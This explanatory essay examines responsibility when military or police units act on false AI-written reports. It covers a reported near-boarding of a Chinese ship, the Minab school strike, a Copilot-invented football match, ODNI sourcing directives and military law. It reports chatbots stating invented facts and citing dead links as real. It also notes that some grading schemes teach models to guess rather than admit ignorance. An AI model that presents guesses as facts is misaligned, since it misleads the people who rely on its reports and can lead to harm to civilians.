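# Who is responsible when a military or intelligence unit acts on a false report written by AI

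## How an AI-written report becomes a basis for military action

Military intelligence is information about an adversary or an area that an armed force collects, interprets and passes to decision-makers. Much of it reaches them as written reports, and analysts now write some of these with large language models (LLMs), AI systems that produce text, such as those behind chatbots. LLMs sometimes present false statements as fact without anyone intending to deceive, an error known as hallucination. If a hallucination gets into an intelligence report, soldiers may act on it. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises CNN's account of such a report, which brought US forces close to boarding a Chinese ship.

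The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time in 2025, its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in a speech covered by Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) made the stronger claim that no human was involved. In most uses, an analyst asks a chatbot a question and puts the answer into a report.

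### From raw information to an order

In a hypothetical case, a military unit operating abroad wants to know what a warehouse outside a port contains. The unit has on file a satellite photograph of lorries at the gate, a public company record, and an intercepted phone call in which the warehouse manager says that twelve engines will arrive on Tuesday.

At the collection stage, the people who gathered the material vouch for where it came from. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the US intelligence agencies. Its January 2015 directive, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, lists what can weaken a source, including poor access, bias, the age of the information and possible deception. Anyone who later opens the transcript assumes that the call took place and that the translation is right. The analyst works out what the engines are for at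 a later stage.

The analyst gives the three documents to a chatbot and asks what the warehouse holds. A few years ago she would have read all three herself, which would have served as a check. The wording of her question matters, since "Which weapons parts are in the warehouse?" assumes that there are some, but normally nobody else looks at it.

The chatbot answers that the warehouse holds twelve drone engines for a local militia. The number comes from the phone call, but none of the documents mention drones or a militia. The analyst is best placed to notice this by going back to the transcript, but she has to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. ODNI's rules encourage that check by calling for citations to the most original source that has the relevant information, which here is the transcript rather than the chatbot. The standard ODNI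 issued in December 2024 for citing public and commercial information also covers AI-generated material, according to Federal News Network. According to an unofficial commentary by Pangea Research, analysts must give enough detail for a reader to judge what the AI tool contributed, since the same model can give a different result when the prompt or settings change. Such a citation shows readers that AI was used, but they still have to find out whether its answer was true.

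Next the analyst asks the chatbot to put the answer into the unit's standard format. The result looks like finished intelligence, an analysed and formatted report that readers assume has been checked. Under ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, a 2015 directive revised in 2023, US analysts should describe the quality of their sources, separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments, and consider other explanations. They should also express likelihood in terms with fixed meanings, so that "likely" means 55 to 80 percent and "almost certain" means 95 to 99 percent.

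When a person writes a report in the standard format, the format is some evidence of the work behind it. An analyst who writes "very likely", for example, has presumably weighed the information. An LLM can produce the same phrase just because it is common in such reports, so the format of an LLM's report is not evidence that anyone did that work.

A supervisor or senior colleague then reviews the draft, and readers elsewhere assume that this person tested its claims. ODNI defines a disseminated analytic product as one that the issuing agency has "reviewed or validated", and agency heads must ensure that their products apply the analytic standards. The depth of review can still vary. A reviewer who has only the draft can judge whether the argument is coherent and whether the citations are present, but has to open the transcript to discover that the call never mentioned drones. AI may soon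 help with review too, since the tools that Ellis described would compare drafts with the agency's standards as well as draft key judgments. That comparison might well catch a missing likelihood term, but a false claim with a citation in the right place is harder to catch.

Human review also lets bad reports through. In February 2026 the director of the CIA ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 intelligence products after an advisory board reviewed hundreds of finished reports from the previous decade (CIA, 2026). The complaint was political bias, not AI, but all 19 were finished reports, and it took a special review to identify them.

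Dissemination is the release of the report to other units, where people who did not write it may act on it. They see the originating unit's name and a familiar layout, but probably not the exchange with the chatbot. If a second unit repeats the claim in its own report, a third may mistake the two reports for independent confirmation. The risk is greater when a report is urgent, because ODNI allows an agency to send it without full sourcing if there is no time to include it, for example in a crisis or in "time-sensitive or unit-level military operations". The agency must then reissue the report with its sources within 30 days. The exception is sensible, but it covers reports that troops are likely to act on before anyone can trace them. ODNI's directives also apply only to agencies that US law counts as part of the intelligence community and to other designated units, so a military command's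 own analysts may work under different rules.

Finally the report reaches a commander, whose staff weigh it against the mission, the forces available and the risk to civilians. An intelligence officer can ask where the claim came from, and a legal adviser can ask whether the warehouse is a lawful target, but unless somebody checks the evidence, both will assume that the building is full of drone engines. The commander assumes that someone earlier in the chain compared the claim with its source. In the example nobody did, and each person had some reason to think that another had. Soldiers raid the warehouse at night, wound a watchman and find that the crates contain engines for irrigation pumps.

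### Why a language model writes falsehoods fluently

An LLM produces text one small piece at a time. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next piece well. When someone asks it a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. No step checks the text against the facts. The same process produces both true and false sentences, which is why they read alike.

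A language model easily learns to reproduce the stock phrases of intelligence writing almost perfectly because they recur often in its training text. The contents of a particular warehouse on a particular day may not appear there at all. The model still assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and in a passage about an armed conflict, the most likely word before "engines" may well be a military one.

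Developers train models to admit when they don't have an answer, but some grading methods discourage this. If a right answer scores one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score zero, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model trained on these scores learns to guess rather than admit it doesn't know.

Giving the model real documents makes a correct answer a good deal more likely. A search program finds relevant files and places their text before the question, so the model can draw on it when answering. But the search may miss the file that matters. If the files don't contain the fact the analyst wants, the model may invent something plausible, as it did with the drones. It can also combine two true statements from different documents into a false one, or cite a real page for a claim the page does not support.

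woborders.blog's *Worse than useless* (2026) records one such exchange with Google's Gemini 3. The blogger wanted details of an air strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and then of a Revolutionary Guards facility next to it. Over the conversation the facility grew into a base with underground missile tunnels and 2,200 to 3,000 troops, at coordinates where the blogger found what looked like an orchard. The blogger could find no source for the tunnels. Part of the story may have had a real origin, a short news passage about a missile brigade in Minab county, which lies on the coast, while the town of Minab is landlocked. When the blogger asked for links to back up the claims about satellite images, Gemini produced some to major news organisations that were dead or misleading. This is one person's account, by someone who disclaims military expertise, and it gives no idea of how often such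 things happen. What it does show is how a scrap of fact can gather precise, official-sounding detail with each further question.

### Outdated data, misreading and forgery

An LLM can produce a false report without hallucinating if it accurately repeats outdated information. If the militia kept drone engines in the warehouse until last year, for example, the model might repeat an old file that was correct when it was written. The remedy is to check the file's date.

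The reader might also misunderstand a correct report from the model. If the evidence supports the judgment that the engines are "likely" for drones, ODNI's scale leaves a 20 to 45 percent chance that they are for something else. A commander who concludes "they have drones" has drawn a mistaken belief from a correct statement. ODNI also forbids writers to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse how probable an event is with how well grounded the judgment is.

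Forgery is different because someone wants the reader to believe a falsehood. Israeli prosecutors indicted two brothers in February 2026, Israel National News reported. The indictment became public in March, after a court lifted a publication ban. Ynet's *Two brothers charged with spying for Iran* lists the charges as impersonation, contact with a foreign agent and giving an enemy information, including information that could be useful to it. Prosecutors allege that the brothers took more than 100,000 shekels from an Iranian agent for material that was largely fabricated.

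In the fullest account of the alleged scheme, the Jerusalem Post reports that the main defendant told the agent he had a friend in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, and then played the friend himself in a group chat. The agent asked for a photograph, then for proof of service, and later tested the supposed soldier with questions. The defendant responded with an AI-generated picture, a doctored document and answers from ChatGPT. He also sold the agent a document, made with ChatGPT, claiming that Israel had a role in the helicopter crash that killed Iran's president, Ebrahim Raisi. He used another chatbot, Grok, to write a story in which a real Iranian citizen, whose details he had found on Telegram, helped Israel kill senior officials. The Iranian authorities arrested and interrogated the man before clearing him.

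Some of the information the agent received may have been real. Prosecutors also allege that the defendant overheard a military acquaintance discussing a decision to strike infrastructure, inferred that the target was Iran, and told the agent that a date had been set. His lawyer calls the indictment outrageous and says the brothers are patriots who set out to trick the enemy.

A forged report can match a hallucinated one word for word, but the forgery comes from someone who intends to deceive, so different checks may catch it. Intelligence services have long experience of asking who a source is and what he wants. Those questions might have exposed the supposed soldier, but they would not have helped with the warehouse report, because the analyst was honest and all three documents were genuine.

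### What "responsible" can mean

The watchman's family, a military inquiry and a foreign ministry might all ask who was responsible for the raid, but each would mean something different by the question. In this example, the unit's leaders had also told analysts that the chatbot was reliable, though they had not tested it, and had set deadlines that left no time to open the sources. The commander relied on the report in good faith. The warehouse was in a country that had not agreed to the raid.

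Causal responsibility means only having contributed to the outcome. The analyst, the reviewer, the commander, the soldier who fired and the company that built the model all contributed. The model did too, in the way a faulty valve contributes to a flood. The translator who translated the phone call perfectly also contributed, though nobody would blame them for the outcome.

Moral responsibility concerns whom it is fair to blame. That usually depends on what a person could have foreseen and whether they had a real chance to act otherwise. In this case, much of the blame falls on the leaders who vouched for an untested tool rather than on the analyst. If they had warned her to open every source and given her an afternoon to do it, most of that blame would fall on her.

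Legal responsibility depends on what a particular body of law forbids or requires. It is called liability when it brings a duty to accept punishment or pay compensation. Serious crimes commonly require intent or recklessness, so it is quite possible that somebody deserves blame but no one in the chain is guilty of a serious crime.

Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences for it. When a unit acts on a false AI-written report, that duty falls first on the commander who gave the order. He must explain the order to his superiors even if he did nothing wrong.

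Under international law, a state is responsible for the wrongful acts of its organs, including its armed forces. If the raid violated the other country's sovereignty, the state that sent the soldiers cannot avoid responsibility by blaming an analyst or a piece of software. Holding the state responsible does not clear the leaders who vouched for the chatbot, though, and a commander can account for his order without admitting moral fault.

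## What happened in the known cases

The near miss with the Chinese ship is the clearest public case of soldiers preparing to act on a report that a chatbot got wrong. It followed much the same path as the warehouse report, except that somebody checked the underlying intelligence before anyone was hurt. Two other cases are useful for comparison. After a US missile strike on a school in Iran killed well over a hundred people, investigators reportedly found a fault other than the AI that critics had been quick to blame. In Britain, a police force relied on a football match that a chatbot had invented. That case is not military, but much more is public about who answered for it.

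### The Chinese ship

CNN broke the story on 18 September 2026 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). CNN's anonymous sources said the false report circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, and caused immediate alarm. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Neither the Pentagon nor US Special Operations Command Pacific, a special forces headquarters in Hawaii, responded to CNN's requests for comment.

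The chain began with an analyst, whom Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) places at Special Operations Command Pacific. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) is less specific, describing an analyst at "Special Operations Command" who used information from the Pacific headquarters. The difference matters for determining who supervised the analyst and whose rules on AI applied, but not for explaining how the error arose.

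The analyst asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo. Raw Story reports that the analyst asked it to analyse the ship's manifest, the list of what it was carrying. Schuler describes the input as intelligence "related to" the manifest, which could mean an intercepted message or another agency's summary. An analyst who had the manifest could have checked the chatbot's answer against it line by line, but one who had only a summary would have had to find the original first. Even the original can be false, since smugglers don't declare nuclear components.

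The chatbot answered by combining open-source information with secret signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. Ynet adds that the secret material was in government databases. That makes it seem unlikely that the analyst used an ordinary public chatbot. But it is unclear whether the tool was a commercial product or one developed for the government, because a government can run a commercial model on its own classified network. A former senior US official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones.

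It is also unclear how the chatbot arrived at nuclear components. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the claim a hallucination and says the chatbot made it up. CNN's sentence, which Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces, says more cautiously that the chatbot "inaccurately" identified the material. The model might have invented the components, misread a technical term for ordinary machinery, or repeated a false claim from a website. In the last case, the analyst could have opened the source and found that it agreed with the chatbot. Officials eventually discovered the error by examining the intelligence behind the report, which makes invention or misreading more likely.

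The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which went out across the military. The report looked like finished intelligence, whereas an officer who received a pasted chatbot answer would probably have asked what it was based on.

Central Command, not the Pacific headquarters, runs US operations in the Middle East, so the people who planned the boarding probably worked for a different organisation from the analyst and may never have met the analyst. They also had some reason to find the claim plausible. *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report on an earlier operation in which US special forces boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean and seized Chinese-made components that officials believed were meant for Iran's missile programme. Anyone who remembered that seizure would not have been surprised by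 a second suspicious cargo from China.

### How well the sources support the story

Four people told CNN that the military made plans to intercept the ship. Only two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board it. One of those two and "another source" said that military aircraft were in the air.

Some retellings make the evidence look stronger than this. Ynet attributes the accounts of both the boarding party and the aircraft to all four sources. Brittiney V, a self-published writer, counts the other source on the aircraft as a fifth person, which CNN's wording permits but does not establish. Raw Story also attributes the account of the analyst's question to the four sources. The CNN passage that Raw Story and Slashdot quote does not give the number of sources for the discovery of the error.

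A single source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". Outsiders cannot easily assess whether the report was entirely false, because CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. Officials may have found that the evidence did not support the nuclear claim without ever learning what was in the hold. The claim that it almost started a war is a guess about how China would have reacted. US forces boarding a Chinese ship in the middle of a war would have been dangerous, but nobody can know whether China would have responded with a protest or with force.

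Officials learned that AI had helped to write the report only when they examined it more closely, just before the operation was due to start. The most important unknown is whether the report failed to disclose AI's role or nobody noticed the disclosure. ODNI's 2024 standard on citing AI-generated material would have called for disclosure, if it applied to this analyst's unit.

It is not publicly known who these officials were or why they decided to look. A routine review before the operation may have caught the error, which would mean the military had a working safeguard, though a very late one. Or one officer may have happened to be suspicious, in which case the ship escaped by luck and the next one might not. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst with the discovery, but this appears to be a misreading of CNN's sentence,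 in which officials make the discovery while examining a report that the analyst had put together. The difference matters for blame, because an analyst who had owned up to the mistake in time would deserve a good deal of credit.

The military called off the operation and the ship continued on its voyage. Brittiney V notes that the ship's name, flag and owner remain undisclosed. The flag matters because a Chinese-owned ship may be registered in another country, and on the high seas a foreign navy normally needs the consent of the country of registration. There is also no public information on whether anyone disciplined the analyst, a supervisor or the people who provided the chatbot.

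CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive, but they gave the public no details, so it is unclear how many there have been. They also warned that the armed services have no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when they identify and select targets. According to Schuler's summary of CNN's findings, different organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what an AI system produces. This was a few months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had published a strategy to speed up the military's use of AI.

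### The school in Minab

In late February 2026, during the American campaign against Iran, a US missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. The blogger later asked Gemini about this strike, and the chatbot's answers played no part in causing it.

Reports of the death toll differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives an estimate of 120 children killed. In March, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, put the number of deaths at more than 150. Particle.news' summary of news coverage, *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, gives a toll of 175 to 180 people, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. The figures differ partly because the lowest counts only children. If 120 of 175 victims were children, they would make up a little over two thirds of the dead, which is consistent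 with the summary's "most".

People briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had created the target's coordinates from outdated intelligence, Air Force Times reports. The intelligence came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the US armed forces with information about foreign militaries. Its database still listed the building as a military site although it had become a school, according to CNN reporting summarised by Particle.news.

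The Los Angeles Times, as summarised by The Decoder, later reported two failures that investigators regarded as central. The military missed an intelligence analyst's note identifying the building as a school, and the relevant computer systems were not connected to each other. The two failures may well be linked, because a correction in one system is of little use to a planner who works in another.

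**The reported fault in Minab was an outdated database record, not a language model's hallucination.** People maintained the database and had failed to update it, and a planner working from a paper copy of the same record would have made the same mistake. This resembles the version of the warehouse case in which the drone engines had been there until the previous year. Minab also differs from the ship case, the other real one, because an analyst had written down the correct answer before the strike. In the ship case, the correct answer may not have existed anywhere until officials went back to the intelligence.

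AI could still have contributed by passing the old record along quickly. According to earlier reports cited by The Decoder, this was the first war in which the US military used AI to select targets on a large scale. Air Force Times, citing the Washington Post, reports that targeting software generated hundreds of coordinates and helped US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is an average of at least one target every 86 seconds. Many people can check targets at once, and planners may have prepared part of the list before the war, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on the school. But a campaign at that speed leaves less time to look for a note in a separate system.

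Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that US forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help choose targets, and that humans approved the strike. An officer can approve a target after reading that it is a military site, without verifying that the description is still true. Air Force Times reports that the inquiries came to focus on whether a human had verified the target, and that those who asked were still waiting for an official explanation.

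Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with only parts of the bombing campaign, blamed humans, not AI. They spoke anonymously, less than three weeks after the strike. The Los Angeles Times later described a stale record and a missed note, which fit their account because both are failures of people and procedures. But these failures do not show how the school got onto the target list. A planner might have taken it directly from the database, or software might have proposed it and an officer might have accepted the proposal without checking. In the second case, automation bias would be part of the explanation even though the software had invented nothing.

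The Decoder adds that AI is supposed to close the gaps that the investigation exposed. A program that searched every database for notes contradicting a proposed target might well have found the analyst's warning. But if a language model did the searching and summarised the results, someone would have to check the summary for the kind of error that nearly sent a boarding party onto the Chinese ship.

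No one is publicly known to have faced discipline for the strike.

### The football match that never took place

In October 2025 a safety advisory group in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from their team's match at Aston Villa on 6 November. Such groups bring together the local council, the police and other services to advise on crowd safety. The group relied on advice from West Midlands Police, which had classed the match as high risk. The force's intelligence report cited, among other evidence, an earlier match in Britain between Maccabi Tel Aviv and the London club West Ham United, but no such match had taken place.

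On 6 January 2026 the force's chief constable, Craig Guildford, gave evidence to the Home Affairs Committee, a group of members of Parliament (MPs) who oversee policing. He told them that an officer had found the match by searching on Google, and he denied that the force used AI. He corrected himself in a letter to the committee dated 12 January. The match had come from Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, and he had learned this only a few days earlier. He had been wrong first about the match and then about its source.

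Two days later Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, published his findings on the force's advice. He concluded that the police had shown confirmation bias, looking for evidence to support a decision they already favoured. They had overstated the threat from Maccabi supporters and understated the threat to them. Cooke also found exaggerated or untrue claims about the disorder around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam in November 2024, and these did not come from Copilot.

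The invented match was therefore one error among several, and the force might have given the same advice without it. Like the other errors, it may have gone unnoticed because an officer who expects to find a history of trouble has little motive to question apparent evidence of one, including a chatbot's answer. Football clubs' past results are public, so anyone could easily have checked whether the two teams had met.

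The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, the minister responsible for policing in England and Wales, told Parliament on 14 January that she no longer had confidence in Guildford. She could not dismiss him, because that power belonged to Simon Foster, the region's elected police and crime commissioner. Guildford retired with immediate effect on 16 January, before Foster had decided whether to dismiss him.

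Guildford, the chief constable, had not put the question to Copilot himself, but he had to account for the error in public. By the time he left, he also had to answer for the force's other false claims and for what he had told MPs, so his departure can't be put down to the chatbot's mistake alone.

Publicity made this possible. The ban had angered politicians, MPs could call the chief constable back to give evidence, and anyone could check a list of past matches and show that one match had never taken place. Nobody outside the US government can check a classified report about a ship whose name is secret. CNN reported the near miss months later, and only because people with inside knowledge spoke to reporters.

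The table compares the three cases. For the two American ones, "nobody publicly known" leaves open the possibility of discipline behind closed doors.

| Case | Who produced the error | Who could have checked it | Who acted on it | Who has answered for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ship, spring 2026 | A chatbot misidentified the cargo, and an analyst put its answer into a report | The analyst, anyone who reviewed the report before release, and the staff planning the boarding | US forces prepared to board, then stopped | Nobody publicly known |
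| School in Minab, February 2026 | The DIA kept an outdated record of the building | The DIA, the planners who used its record, and the officers who approved the target | US forces carried out the strike | Nobody publicly known |
| Maccabi Tel Aviv ban, October 2025 | Copilot invented a match, and a police officer used it as evidence | The officer, senior police and the safety advisory group | The safety advisory group barred the supporters | The chief constable, who retired after the home secretary declared that she had lost confidence in him |

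## The view that the analyst and the commander are responsible

The official American position is that defense personnel will use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" with AI and remain responsible for its development, deployment and use. The Pentagon adopted this position in 2020 as the first of five ethical principles for the technology, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020). Schuler reports that the Pentagon has kept its responsible AI principles while pushing for faster adoption.

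The Defense Innovation Board, the advisory panel that proposed the principles, would also have made people responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems, according to a summary by ANSI (2019), the American standards institute. The Pentagon's version leaves that word out. An analyst who uses a chatbot carefully and still passes on an error has used the tool responsibly, but under the board's wording she would also have to answer for the result.

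US intelligence agencies work under the stricter wording. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive on the agencies' use of AI, makes personnel responsible and accountable for the "analysis, decisions, and outcomes" they derive with AI's help. They must understand how each tool should be used and be able to challenge, reject or replace its findings. Agencies must also have a process for working out who is accountable when a tool's output is inaccurate. The directive largely exempts free public chatbots that an agency has not modified, but a tool with access to secret intercepts is unlikely to be one. The directive's risk-management rules rest on a Biden-era memorandum that President Trump rescinded in June 2026, so their current force is unclear, but the clause on personnel does not depend on those rules.

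Trump's replacement memorandum also puts accountability in the chain of command. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes that chain as running from the American people through the president to the warfighter. The Council on Foreign Relations contrasts this with leaving accountability to outside regulators. However, the sentence in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) that holds commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable" concerns civil liberties and privacy, not the accuracy of intelligence. Britain's similar doctrine, set out in the Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on AI, calls for clear human responsibility for AI systems and accountability for their outcomes.

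### The case for the doctrine

A chatbot has no duties, and it cannot promise to be careful, explain its actions to a court martial or be demoted. If the military blamed the chatbot for a false report, nobody would have to answer for it, and everyone who handles the next report would have a little less reason to check it.

Analysts have always had to rely on material produced by others, such as translations, databases and informants' stories. By issuing a report, an analyst tells its readers that they can rely on it. If an informant lied to her, she can say so in her defence, but she must still explain why she believed him. The doctrine treats a chatbot's answer the same way. Civilian agencies have reached a similar view. The US Geological Survey does not allow its scientists to list an AI tool as an author, and it requires the human authors to verify the tool's output before publication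 and take full responsibility for accuracy.

The commander is responsible because the commander decides to act. An analyst may not know whether a report will lead to another satellite photograph or to a boarding party, but the commander does, and so can judge how much certainty the decision needs. Weak evidence about a ship's cargo may justify watching the ship, but not sending armed troops onto it during a war.

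Under the doctrine, everyone in the chain also knows before the operation who will have to explain it, and nobody needs to understand how a language model works to identify that person.

### What Directives 203 and 206 demand

It would be unfair to hold analysts responsible without telling them what careful work involves. ODNI explains what it involves mainly in two directives, 203 on analytic standards and 206 on sources.

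Directive 203 requires analysts to consider contrary information and be alert to the influence of others' earlier judgments. A report should state any assumption its argument depends on and explain what would follow if that assumption were wrong. ODNI considers alternative explanations particularly important when a judgment is very uncertain or when an unlikely event would have serious effects. The nuclear claim about the Chinese ship seems to meet both conditions. A report that followed the directive would have considered what else the cargo might be, such as ordinary industrial machinery, and identified evidence that would make one explanation more likely than the other.

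ODNI's directive asks analysts for the most accurate judgment that the available information allows, which can still be wrong. Analysts should not avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of error. They must also deliver their analysis in time for someone to use it. An analyst who spends a week checking a report about a ship that will be in port tomorrow also fails to meet the standard.

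Directive 206 is more practical. Whenever a judgment depends on a source, the analyst must add a numbered endnote with enough detail for a reader to find it. ODNI also strongly encourages analysts to state the strengths and weaknesses of their sources as a whole. If the agency would not normally store a source, such as a phone conversation or a chat transcript, it must keep a record of it for at least a year. ODNI wrote that rule in 2015, long before analysts had chatbots, but its wording would cover a chatbot's answer that an analyst cited. With such a record, an investigator of the ship report could see what the analyst asked the chatbot and where the mention of nuclear components first appeared.

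*Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, Mason's blog post for the software company Babel Street, reproduces an example from ODNI's 2024 citation standard that describes a generative AI source by giving the tool's name and the full prompt. A commander who saw such a note beneath the nuclear claim would at least have known that the claim came from a chatbot.

An analyst who followed both directives would almost certainly have had to open the intelligence behind the chatbot's answer, because it is difficult to cite the most original source without finding it. But Directive 206 covers only the types of report that agencies have put on a central list, and agencies can ask for exemptions. A quick report from a special operations headquarters may not be on the list, and the directive may not apply to that headquarters.

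### Dereliction of duty

ODNI's two directives set no punishments, but members of the US armed forces can face punishment for dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the military's criminal law. The Manual for Courts-Martial requires prosecutors to prove that the accused had a particular duty, that they knew or reasonably should have known of it, and that they failed to perform it, whether wilfully, through neglect or through "culpable inefficiency", meaning inefficiency without a reasonable excuse.

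Neglect means failing to take the care that a reasonably prudent person would have taken in the same circumstances. Ineptitude is a defence, so a recruit who tries hard at rifle training and still fails to qualify is not derelict. The maximum punishment for neglect includes three months' confinement, or eighteen if the neglect causes death or grievous bodily harm. For wilful dereliction that causes no such injury, it includes six months' confinement and a bad-conduct discharge.

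No public information shows that anyone has considered charges over the ship report, so applying the elements means filling in some facts.

**The analyst.** The duty to check a claim before issuing it could come from a regulation, an order, a unit's standing procedures or the custom of the service, so prosecutors would not need to show that Directives 203 and 206 applied. Most trained analysts would find it hard to deny knowing about this duty, so the argument would be about whether they neglected it. The prosecution could point to the gravity of the claim and to officials' discovery of the error once they examined the underlying intelligence. The defence could ask what a prudent analyst in that unit would have done. If supervisors had recommended the chatbot, given no training on its errors and praised fast work, other analysts may have been issuing reports in the same way. CNN's finding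 that the military had no single standard for verifying AI output would also help the defence. If the unit had ordered analysts to check every AI-generated claim, the case for neglect would be stronger, and the prosecution could also charge an analyst who knew of the order with disobeying it.

The analyst may also have been a civilian. Military law covers civilians who accompany the armed forces in the field during a declared war or a contingency operation, but an office in Hawaii would probably not count as the field. A civilian analyst would more likely face a reprimand, dismissal or the loss of a security clearance.

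It is not known whether anyone reviewed the ship report before its release. If someone did, their responsibility would depend on what the job required. A reviewer assigned to check only the format and secrecy markings could have done that properly and still let the nuclear claim through. A reviewer who approved the report without opening any of the evidence they were supposed to test would have a much weaker defense.

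The commander in charge of the boarding had a duty to use reasonable care in deciding to act, but that duty does not normally include reading raw intercepts. Commanders depend on their staff, and the report's standard format gave this one some reason to assume that an analyst had done the work. Officials also examined the intelligence before anyone boarded the ship. If they did so on the commander's instructions, or under a procedure the commander had set up, the check is evidence of care. A charge would be more plausible against a commander who knew the claim came from a chatbot and launched the operation without asking anyone to check it.

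The analyst's own commander, probably in another headquarters, had the separate duty of supervising how the analysts worked. A failure in that duty would have more to do with the rules for using the chatbot than with the ship.

A commander can lose a post without committing a crime. About a week after the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman was in a collision, an admiral relieved its captain because of "a loss of confidence in his ability to command", according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. The doctrine relies on this form of accountability most. It does not require proof of neglect, so a superior can remove a commander whom a court martial would acquit.

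### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective.

The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so Article 57 does not bind it as a treaty. It is a party to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare. It also accepts that customary law, which binds states without a treaty, requires feasible precautions to protect civilians in an attack. In 2023, the Pentagon revised its *Law of War Manual* to instruct its forces to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

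"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, taking military and humanitarian considerations into account. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it added that commanders have to decide using the information reasonably available to them at the time. A planner with an hour to prepare a strike on a moving target can therefore do less checking than one who chose a building months ago. But the planner still has some checking to do, because a file that a colleague could open in five minutes is reasonably available even if nobody has opened it.

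The rule fits the Minab strike better than the ship case. The protocol defines an attack as an act of violence against an adversary, and boarding a merchant ship may involve no violence. In Minab, an analyst had already recorded that the building was a school, so the military as a whole had the information. It is much less clear whether an individual planner could feasibly have found the note, because it was apparently in a system that did not connect with the planner's own. The military could have connected the systems before the war, but a planner with a long list of targets could not have done so that morning.

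### Why an honest mistake is rarely a war crime

The law judges a commander on how the situation looked at the time. The usual precedent is the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who ordered his troops to destroy homes and infrastructure across northern Norway in 1944 because he expected a Soviet pursuit, which never came. In 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg accepted that he had honestly believed the destruction was necessary and acquitted him on that charge, though it convicted him on others. A modern commander who relied on a convincing false report would make much the same argument.

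Under US military law, an honest mistake about the facts is a defence to any offence that requires a specific intention or actual knowledge, even if the mistake was careless. For most other offences, the mistake must also have been reasonable. A careless commander may therefore have a defence to a charge of intentionally attacking civilians but not to one of dereliction through neglect. The polish of an AI-written report makes a commander's claim of honest belief more credible and the belief itself more reasonable.

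War crimes usually require more than carelessness. The Geneva Conventions list "wilful killing" of protected people among their gravest breaches. The Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, covers intentional attacks on civilians, although the United States is not a party to it. Some international judges have held that recklessness, or knowingly taking a serious risk, can be enough. A commander who had heard that a chatbot regularly invented military sites, and who bombed one based only on its output, could perhaps meet that test, but a commander who had no idea that AI was involved almost certainly could not.

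The doctrine of command responsibility doesn't close this gap. It makes commanders criminally liable for their subordinates' war crimes if the commanders knew or had reason to know about them and failed to prevent or punish them. Under the Rome Statute, it can be enough that a military commander should have known, which comes close to a negligence standard. But a subordinate must still have committed a crime. An analyst who honestly passes on a hallucination has not committed a war crime, so there was none for the commander to prevent or punish. In the ship case, the analyst was probably not even a subordinate of the commander who planned the boarding.

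Officers also use "command responsibility" more broadly to mean that commanders answer for everything their units do or fail to do. The Pentagon's principles and the White House's statements about the chain of command reflect this broader sense. They give superiors a reason to demand an explanation and perhaps to end a commander's career, but they don't create a crime.

### The moral crumple zone

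The best-known phrase among critics of the doctrine, "moral crumple zone", comes from Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can protect the system's reputation in a similar way, by taking the blame when it fails, even if they had little control over what happened.

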